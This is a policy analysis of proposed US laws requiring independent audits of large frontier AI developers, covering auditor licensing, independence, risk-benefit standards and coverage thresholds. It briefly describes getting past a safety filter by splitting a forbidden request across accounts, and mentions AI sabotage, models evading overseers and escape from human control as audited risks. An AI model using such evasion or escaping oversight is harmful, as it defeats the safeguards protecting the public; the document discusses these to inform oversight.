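# Six-Monthly Independent Audits of Large Frontier AI Developers: The Proposal and Its Feasibility

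## What it means to audit a frontier AI developer

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, outsiders examine how a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models manages their dangers. The auditors have access to records, systems and staff that the public does not. They report whether the company's statements about safety are true and whether its conduct meets a standard, such as a law or the company's own written rules. Accountants have done comparable work on company finances since the nineteenth century, but the practice is very new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found a good deal of outside testing, but no auditing that met their full definition.

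In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed to make such audits compulsory. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the audit requirement would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence to audit AI developers. According to Roll Call, that organisation would verify twice a year that the developer complies with the bill's safety requirements, and would also assess whether the developer's plan for controlling risk is adequate. These are different tasks, and whether anyone could do them every six months depends a good deal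 on what each involves.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The US laws and bills on this subject define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Most also set a size threshold for developers, which varies from one text to the next, so that the heaviest duties fall only on a "large frontier developer".

Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by capability, so that a model or system belongs to it if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They prefer this because capability bears directly on risk, while computing power is only a proxy for it. That proxy has also become weaker, because developers now get much of their improvement from a later phase of trial-and-error training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it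 answers, rather than from the long initial phase of training that lawmakers first had in mind. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a threshold based on the number of operations is easier to administer than a capability ranking, and that a company can use it to predict whether the law will apply. I expect legislators to keep using it for that reason.

A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The federal bills call it a "frontier AI framework" and define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that certain kinds of model behaviour will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. Frameworks began as a voluntary practice, and by May 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party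 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Frameworks usually cover chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system.

The company writes the framework itself, so how much an auditor can check depends on how precise the framework is. A company that commits to almost nothing can comply fully with its own framework. Brundage and colleagues found that existing frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards loosely. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to applicable law and good industry practice as well as to the companies' own claims.

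### One rule and three kinds of check

Suppose a framework bars a company from releasing a model that can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, unless a filter blocks requests for that kind of help. This rule is invented, but its form is typical.

Before the rule can take effect, someone has to find out whether the model has the ability. They do this with a model evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The testers might give the model laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. They would want a version of the model with its refusals removed, since a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Even then, although getting detailed and correct instructions from the model shows that it has the ability, failing to get them does not show that it lacks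 the ability, because the testers may have had too little time or asked in the wrong way. More generally, Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

If the model has the ability, the rule applies, and a compliance audit checks whether the company did what its framework and the law require. The auditor uses system logs, approval emails and interviews with staff to check whether the filter was running on the day of release and whether it covered every route by which customers reach the model, or only the company's own app. The auditor also checks whether the evaluation came before the decision to release and whether the testers examined the version that went on sale. At this stage, the auditor assesses the filter's quality only as far as the rule specifies it.

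The filter rule is easy to audit because it specifies a safeguard and a time. Frameworks also contain less specific commitments, and Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to audit them. A reviewer can apply the text as it stands, translate it into a list of controls and check that each is in place, or translate it into a set of processes and check how well developed each one is. Translating the text takes work and involves choices. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, two competent auditors may well draw up different lists of controls.

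An adequacy assessment is a judgement of whether the framework reduces risk enough, even if the company follows it exactly. In the example, the assessor would try to get past the filter, perhaps by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and sending them from several accounts. Academic researchers have demonstrated this method, and Brundage and colleagues report that investigators later found it in real use. The assessor would also ask whether the rule covers the right situations. A filter on customer requests does not stop a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it elsewhere. It also does not cover employees who worked with an unfiltered version for months before release. The assessor needs expertise in biology and in attacks on AI systems, as well as a standard for how much risk is tolerable, which neither logs nor the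 company's own framework can provide.

The verdicts can easily differ. A company that turns on an excellent filter two days late has broken its rule, though it may have put nobody in danger, while a company that turns on a weak filter on time passes the compliance audit. The most awkward case is when a poor evaluation misses the ability. The rule then never applies, the company releases the model without a filter, and an auditor who only compares conduct with rules finds nothing wrong.

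The literature has no settled definition of "audit". Homewood and colleagues use compliance "review" when a company voluntarily submits to a check against its own rules, and keep "audit" for checks against legal obligations, which tend to be more formal and give more assurance. For Brundage and colleagues, an audit combines verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true, with evaluation, which they define broadly to include the study of organisations as well as models. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information, so skilled testing of a model through its public interface is useful but doesn't meet their definition of an audit. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by assurance level, which indicates how deep an audit went and how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

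### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent if it has no stake in what it finds. Few auditors in any field meet that standard exactly, so professions approximate it with rules. Brundage and colleagues propose rules for AI that come largely from financial auditing. The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and the fee should not depend on the result. The auditing firm should keep its consulting business separate from its auditing, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should observe a waiting period. An internal audit department does not count as independent, however much freedom the company gives it.

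Some of these rules fit AI badly. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees counts as a threat to independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay under such a limit, and the authors suggest that AI may need a higher one. Many of the people who best understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, so the proposal is to bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them assist if they disclose their shareholdings. That seems to me a reasonable compromise, though it gives up some independence to get competent auditors.

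The harder problem is that the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. A fixed fee does not solve this, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, but found little evidence about which would work and recommended none.

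### Outside testing by invitation

Before any US law required outside testing, developers typically ran their own tests on a new model and gave a few chosen organisations early access to test it. At release, the developer published a system card, its own report on the model's properties and risks. The invited testers included two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private contracts governed the work, and developers had substantial influence over its timing, its scope and what the testers could publish.

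*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest account of how this went. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, so they know the conditions first-hand but would also benefit from more demand for audits. They report several successes. British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR examined the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the authors count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels. METR also read the unredacted version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

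Most testers had far less to work with. They could send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer could. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Sometimes the developer updated the model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results, or switched to a weaker version without telling anyone when its servers were overloaded. Companies often refused to guarantee that they would not train on the testers' material, even though a model can't be tested fairly on questions it has already seen. Some system cards did not even name the outside testers.

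Developers had some good reasons to be careful about giving reviewers access. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its models also learns where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at publicly traded firms between 2000 and 2020. They think companies can manage much of this danger by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Banks and cloud-computing firms already submit to private security reviews, which sometimes uncover weaknesses the firms can then fix. Security concerns are therefore a better reason to control reviewers' access than to refuse it.

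For the invented biological rule, invitation-only testing would have covered at least part of the evaluation. It would seldom have established whether the filter was running at release, or whether managers followed their own procedure when they approved the model. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they found little third-party work on whether safeguards would hold against a clearly specified attacker. Testers typically could not examine the systems that companies used only internally. Readers of a system card also could not tell whether the company had left out or toned down an unwelcome finding.

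Some efforts to close the gap began before 2026. Anthropic and the technology company G42 had each committed to commission outside reviews of compliance with their frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluation, but signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories must arrange the evaluation only if they can find qualified assessors, which suggests the drafters were not sure there would be enough of them.

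### The events of 2026

US states acted alongside Congress. A frontier safety bill had already passed in Illinois when the June draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the audit and transparency provisions from their long draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In November Trahan published a summary of a reworked version. The full text of that version had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

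| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act, with audits every six months |
| 23 July | The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with yearly audits |
| July | Illinois enacts the first state law to require yearly audits |
| September | California enacts laws on who may audit AI developers |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to take in outside evaluators |
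| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a reworked FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand |

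## The Great American AI Act: audits every six months above $500 million in revenue

Most of the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June deals with matters other than audits, including AI lessons in schools, employment statistics and cybersecurity, but its early sections set up the audit scheme. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework (section 111) and to hire a licensed outside auditor to check it (section 112). Section 101 defines the terms, and section 102 would establish CAISI in statute, fund it and make it responsible for licensing the auditors. In exchange, developers would be exempt for three years from state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

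### Which developers the draft covers

The audit duty applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and trial-and-error training. The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a laboratory inside a large corporation can meet the revenue threshold even if it sells little itself. Read literally, the definition of an affiliate covers only control through an intermediary, which would leave out a parent that owns the laboratory directly, though the drafters are very unlikely to have intended that.

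Developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish a report on each new model and notify CAISI of serious safety incidents. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, confirms that they do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

Before the draft, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. One reason is that compute thresholds can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Another reason is that some dangers come from the company rather than the model. A company can lose an algorithmic secret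 to a foreign government or hire a saboteur, and no test of a model would reveal either. They compared AI developers with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight, unlike a drug, which usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A high size threshold also spares start-ups and lets regulators focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

These are good reasons to audit organisations, including their staff and procedures, but weaker reasons to measure size by revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause instead applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending is the better measure because research and development creates the risk, and sales may come years later or never.

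A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model above the threshold, but sold nothing, would fall below even the $50 million line, because investment isn't revenue. It would not have to provide a framework, undergo an audit or tell CAISI if someone stole the model, for as long as it kept the model for its own use. Fast-growing companies would also get a delay, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. A company that first took in more than $500 million in 2028 would have no audit duty until January 2029, whatever it had released in the meantime. The sponsors' July bill tied coverage to research spending, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

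### How CAISI would license auditors

An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its audit methods, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The director of CAISI may convene expert panels for advice on particular risks. Before granting a licence, the director must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant audits reach the required level of safety in each category of catastrophic risk.

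No auditor could honestly promise that. An audit can find weak safeguards and recommend better ones, but the developer decides whether to adopt them.

The draft leaves most of the detail on auditor independence to CAISI, so nobody could tell how independent the auditors would be until CAISI wrote its rules. Applicants would disclose their funding sources and check their own leaders and staff for conflicts of interest, as defined by CAISI. The developer would still choose its auditor, and a duty to "retain" an auditor normally means paying it. Section 112 does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor or how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

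The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) justifies using private organisations by calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", which is more an assertion than an argument. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped to develop the idea of independent verification organisations, gives a better reason in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She writes that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market with guaranteed clients would plausibly draw money and talent into the field. But if the science is as immature as Hadfield believes, CAISI would have to certify applicants' methods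 as adequate before anyone knew which methods were adequate.

Politics probably mattered as well. Axios reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the White House had told Congress in March not to create a new federal body to make rules on AI. Giving an existing office a larger role and having private firms do the inspections comes closer to that position than creating a new agency would.

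CAISI would need to grow quickly to carry out its role. The draft authorises $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and Trahan's office puts the current appropriation at $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised money. The draft therefore also lets CAISI charge auditors and large developers fees, up to its costs, and spend the proceeds without a further vote. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

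The timetable is the weakest part of the licensing scheme. After enactment, the Commerce Department has 60 days to establish CAISI under the new law and a further three months to appoint a director. Each large developer must hire its auditor within a year of enactment. That leaves the director about seven months to propose rules, take public comments, issue final rules, examine applicants' plans and grant licences. Developers' first frameworks under the law are also due one year after enactment, so an auditor who started on time might find little conduct under the new rules to examine. Both sections expire three years after enactment unless Congress renews them. With audits at months 12, 18, 24 and 30, a developer would go through about four rounds before the law lapsed.

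### The audit itself

Under the draft, a single licensed organisation would perform a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment together, as one "audit and assessment". The compliance audit checks the developer's conduct against sections 111 and 112. Section 111 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit also checks conduct against the company's own rules. The adequacy assessment covers the framework as well as the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards.

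Section 111 requires frameworks to cover a good deal that an auditor can check for compliance. A framework has to explain how the company identifies and tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights, and responds to incidents. It must also cover the danger from models used only in-house, including the danger that such a model gets around its overseers. Under section 112, the developer must give its auditor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The company may impose narrowly tailored security and confidentiality rules, but the auditor has to describe any material restriction in the report. That is enough access to check a rule such as the invented one about a filter on biological requests.

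After each audit, the auditor sends CAISI a report on the audit's scope, methods, findings and recommended corrections. The lead partner signs a statement that the report is accurate and that the firm has no conflict of interest. The developer then has 30 days to send CAISI its own account of the main findings and the changes it intends to make, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether those changes are enough. Within another 14 days, the developer tells the auditor what action, "if any", it has taken. A developer that used all 44 days would finish this process about four and a half months before the next audit was due.

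Between reports, the auditor must tell CAISI within seven days if new information or a newly discovered ability overturns an earlier favourable finding. The developer has seven days to respond and must describe what it has done within 21 days of the auditor's report. CAISI may also order an extra audit, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, or to check whether a second audit reproduces the findings of the first. It may require some developers to accept continuous oversight.

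The bill is inconsistent about the length of the regular audit cycle. Three provisions in section 112 describe it as six-monthly, but the one on extra audits allows CAISI to demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months". Most likely, an earlier version had a yearly cycle and this line was not updated.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Section 101 gives the auditor a standard for judging whether safeguards are adequate. They are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In symbols, the model passes if B > p × L, where B is the expected benefit, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and p is the probability of that catastrophe with the safeguards in place.

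An auditor would struggle to get the evidence needed to estimate each of these quantities. Estimating p requires knowing what the model can do, how often its safeguards fail, and how many capable people would try to misuse it. Tests can help with the first two, but the number of capable attackers is a question for intelligence agencies, and section 112 entitles the auditor only to the developer's information. Estimating L requires predicting how far an epidemic or a cyberattack would spread. Estimating B requires predicting what the model will contribute to production and science, and the company under audit owns most of the relevant data. The answer also depends on what the model is compared with, which the draft doesn't settle. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, the new one may add little benefit, though perhaps little risk either.

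An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison of benefits and risk depends on p. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over its life, and its only danger is a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when weighing regulations, so the loss from an attack would be $1 trillion. The benefits equal the expected loss when p is 2 per cent.

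| Assumed chance of the attack with no filter | Expected loss with no filter | Expected loss if a filter stops nine attacks in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | $5 billion |

Without a filter, the model passes at 1 per cent and fails at 5 per cent. Two careful experts could easily differ by that much in their estimates for an event that has never happened. With a filter as good as the table assumes, the model passes in every row. If the filter stops only half of the attacks, the model fails in the bottom row, with an expected loss of $25 billion.

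Larger catastrophes make the problem worse. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the loss is $100 trillion and the break-even probability falls to one in 5,000. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event is rarer than that would take about 15,000 independent trials in which it never happened. Nobody can run such trials for a pandemic, so the auditor's figure would be a judgement, however many tests the auditor ran.

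The standard would also give some strange results even with perfect information. If the benefits were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, a model with a 10 per cent chance of killing 100,000 people would pass, which few people would call acceptable. The test also leaves out whether a cheap precaution is worth taking. At a 0.5 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss of $5 billion is less than the $20 billion benefit, so the model passes with no filter, even if a $10 million filter would prevent nine-tenths of the loss. A better test would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it prevents.

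It is also unclear whether the auditor should add risks together. The auditor has to assess mitigation for each category of catastrophic risk, which in the draft means (1) help with weapons of mass destruction, (2) cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and (3) escape from human control. If each category has an expected loss of $8 billion, each loss is smaller than the $20 billion benefit, but together they come to $24 billion. The definition refers to a model's overall level of risk, while the reporting rule requires a finding in each category, so an auditor could defend either verdict.

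The standard still has some merit, because zero risk is unattainable and others can dispute the values of B, p and L that an auditor has to write down. CAISI could make the results more consistent by prescribing common assumptions, since the draft requires it to set minimum requirements for audits. Without such assumptions, each organisation would apply the methods in its own licensed plan, and a developer could choose the organisation whose methods suited it.

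### Consequences for the developer

A developer faces very different legal consequences for breaking its own framework than for having an inadequate one. Breaking the framework violates section 111 and carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. The same maximum applies under section 112 to a developer that fails to hire an auditor, refuses access, doesn't keep the records, fails to file its response or makes material misstatements in it. None of these provisions penalises a developer because its auditor judged its framework inadequate. The developer must report the criticism and describe its plans, but it may decline to change anything. The Commerce Department could narrow this gap by using its section 111 power to make rules on risk thresholds and methods, since a weak framework might then break a binding rule.

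The draft also does not require government approval for a release, and Zweifel-Keegan emphasises that it gives no agency a veto. The text only partly supports Hadfield's claim in the Washington Examiner that an attorney general can ask a court to block a product if a verifier finds it too dangerous to release. An attorney general may seek an injunction to ensure compliance with section 111 or 112. If a company's framework forbids release without a certain safeguard and the company is about to release anyway, a court could plausibly order it to wait. But a court would have no violation to stop if the company were following a poor framework to the letter. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions whether transparency and audits are enough when the risks are hard to foresee, a doubt that is strongest when a company complies with a poor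 framework.

Auditors may refer violations to the US Attorney General and to any state attorney general who has opted into the scheme. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that referral becomes mandatory when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. This duty applies only if the developer's failure to comply with section 112 poses the risk, and the auditor must then refer the matter within seven days. A dangerous model from a fully compliant developer would not trigger the duty, although the auditor would still have to warn CAISI if the danger overturned an earlier finding.

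The fines are heavy by the standard of the state laws, which cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Whether they would deter a developer depends partly on its revenue. One violation lasting a full year could cost $365 million, or 73 per cent of revenue for a developer just over the threshold and less than 2 per cent for one with $20 billion. Deterrence also depends on enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft was "just words on paper" without federal staff to pursue violations.

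The draft sends audit reports to CAISI and participating state attorneys general, and exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI would publish only periodic, redacted summaries of findings across companies, so customers or investors might never hear of a company's bad result.

One clause in section 102 could obstruct enforcement. When a company provides information to CAISI under CAISI's listed duties, the clause prohibits federal and state governments from using that information to regulate the company. Those duties include receiving audit results, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the prohibition covers audit material, which would undermine much of section 112. The drafters presumably had voluntary information-sharing in mind, and a one-line exception would fix the problem.

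### Consequences for the auditor

Nobody can sue a licensed organisation for losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it has audited, except for death or serious physical injury that results from its wilful misconduct. There is no exception for property damage, however large. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An auditor who followed the draft's duties and CAISI's rules has not committed wilful misconduct as a matter of law. The drafters borrowed the definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that protects makers of emergency medical products, and the text still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

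There is a reasonable argument for shielding auditors from lawsuits. A small specialist firm could not pay the claims that would follow a catastrophe or easily insure against them, so without protection there might be no applicants. But the threat of a lawsuit also helps keep auditors careful. The draft forbids auditors to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but its fines apply only to developers, which leaves loss of the licence as the main sanction.

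That sanction is severe, and it discourages auditors from being honest about past mistakes, although the rest of the scheme depends on that honesty. The director must revoke a licence if, among other grounds, the organisation loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete, or if models it has verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" the acceptable level of mitigation. An auditor that approved a model in March and discovers in May that the approval was wrong must report the error to CAISI within seven days, and that report is evidence for revoking its licence. CAISI would do better if it could distinguish careless work from a sound judgement that later evidence overturned.

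### Why six months, and who objected

The documents the sponsors published with the draft give no reason for the six-month interval. In their op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue that audits would test whether safety practices are "real and effective", but don't say how often audits should happen. Neither the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* nor the sponsors' launch statements in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explain the interval.

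The obvious justification for six-monthly audits is that models change quickly. This is a stronger reason to check compliance every six months than to reassess adequacy that often. A company makes many decisions about releases and safeguards in a year, and an auditor who arrives after six months finds fresher records and witnesses who remember more. But section 111 requires the company to review its framework only once a year, so every second adequacy assessment might cover an unchanged text, though perhaps one applied to new models. The seven-day reports and the extra audits already address sudden changes. The six-monthly cycle adds a regular, complete examination, but it requires twice as many audits as a yearly rule and increases the demand for auditors accordingly.

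The technology trade association NetChoice welcomed the draft on the day of its release, mainly because it would create one federal standard. But it asked for changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that it said could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records. "Entrepreneurs" is a poor description of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the concern about secrets has more substance. A private auditor would receive unredacted records, and reports would go to CAISI and every state attorney general who opted in. Each recipient adds to the risk of a leak. To limit that risk, the draft includes the confidentiality rules for auditors, a secure channel for reports and the exemption from information requests.

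NetChoice (2026) raised a more serious objection a week before the draft, in testimony against Illinois's audit bill. It argued that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so companies would face penalties for failing to meet requirements that nobody could meet. The federal draft partly answers this by requiring CAISI to set minimum requirements and license the auditors. But it also makes the timing worse, because Illinois's bill gave companies until January 2028, while the federal draft allows one year from enactment and then requires audits twice as often. Supporters of audits can fairly reply that standards rarely appear before someone needs them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported using verification organisations, arguing that going without them was riskier.

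In their June and July announcements, the sponsors did not reply directly to NetChoice. On 9 June, as opposition grew, Trahan indicated that the text could change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The bill she and Obernolte introduced six weeks later had yearly audits. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping improve the draft, but did not mention industry.

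## The FRONTIER Act: yearly audits, with licensed assessors for the largest developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, splits the June draft's single six-monthly examination into two. Every "large" frontier developer must commission a compliance audit once a year. Only a "very large" one must also hire a licensed IVO for an adequacy assessment every six months.

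### Two jobs for two auditors

Section 4 requires the compliance auditor to be a third party with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor does not need a federal licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any material departures. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have the power to enforce it.

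The developer must give this auditor access to its unredacted records, systems and staff, but it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they make it harder for the auditor to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

Very large developers must also retain an IVO under section 5. The IVO decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but section 5(f)(1) requires a report at least once every six months. In the official summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls the IVO's assessment "ongoing" and gives no interval.

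This is an odd way to assign the intervals, since the case for frequent checks is stronger for compliance than for adequacy. One defence is that an adequacy assessment covers not only the text of the framework but also governance, monitoring and safeguards, both for models the company releases and for those it uses internally. A new model can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the framework stays the same.

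In practice, very large developers would get frequent compliance checks. After each assessment, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the IVO's determination of whether the company followed its framework. To make that determination, the IVO would have to check compliance twice a year, in addition to the other auditor's yearly check. The bill allows one firm to do both jobs, which would avoid some duplication.

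The public would learn much more than under the June draft, which kept the reports confidential. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each compliance audit and each assessment within 30 days of receiving it. If federal or participating state officials think a company has blacked out too much of an assessment, they can ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

The starting dates differ too. Compliance audits begin a year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Frameworks are due on the same day, so the first auditors might still have almost nothing to audit. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the government first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This fixes the worst problem in the June timetable, because no company would have to hire an IVO before one was available.

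This trigger does not guarantee that enough IVOs will be available. Read literally, it would start the one-year period for every very large developer once a single IVO had room for a single client. If no other firm obtained a licence in that year, all but one of the developers would be in breach and face fines of up to $1 million a day. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity for all the companies that need it.

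### Which developers each test reaches

The new size tests use a developer's and its affiliates' combined totals for the preceding 36 months. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which average about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year. The tests are applied on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would no longer remain exempt until the following January.

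The biggest changes are for middle-sized companies, as the invented examples in the table show. Each company's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years.

| Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million | $1.5 billion | Audit and assessment every six months | Yearly compliance audit only |
| $600 million | $300 million | Audit and assessment every six months | Neither |
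| $20 million | $500 million | Neither | Yearly compliance audit only |
| None | $1 billion | Neither | Neither |

A company in the top row gets no outside scrutiny of whether its framework is any good, even though it may train models as dangerous as a larger rival's. But this lets the few qualified assessors concentrate on the few largest developers.

Developers do not publish a figure that matches the bill's definition of AI development spending, so placing companies takes some guesswork. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies the $500 million test would cover. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta each take in well over $100 billion a year, so they pass every revenue test. The other entries below are inferences that assume the company has trained a model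 above the computing threshold.

| Developer | June draft: over $500 million in yearly revenue | July bill: yearly compliance audit | July bill: assessment at least every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown |
| Meta | Yes | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown |
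| OpenAI | Yes, according to Tech Times | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown | Probably; exact AI spending unknown |
| Anthropic | Yes, according to Tech Times | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown | Probably; exact AI spending unknown |
| xAI | Yes, according to Tech Times | Very likely; exact AI spending unknown | Unknown; depends partly on which of Elon Musk's other companies count as affiliates |
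| Safe Superintelligence | No, unless it has begun to sell something | No, unless its revenue has passed $50 million | No, unless its revenue has passed $5 billion |

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the laboratory Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligent system. The July bill counts research spending only in combination with revenue, so a laboratory without revenue could spend any amount on research and never be required to have an audit.

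A frontier developer with too little revenue to be audited would still have some duties, which is an improvement on the June draft. Any developer that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it has good reason to believe that someone has stolen the model's weights or that it has lost control of the model. Auditing these smaller developers too would require dropping the revenue test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

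The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds, but Congress would have to pass a new law to lower them. The bill requires officials to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware when they raise the thresholds. Those advances are an argument for lower thresholds, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power and money.

### Minimum standards for safety frameworks

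Under the June draft, a company could comply with the law by exactly following a weak framework. To address this, section 3(b) of the July bill requires the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. These must address each subject that frameworks have to cover under section 4(a), a list much like the June draft's. Companies' own frameworks would be due about six months after the deadline for the minimum requirements.

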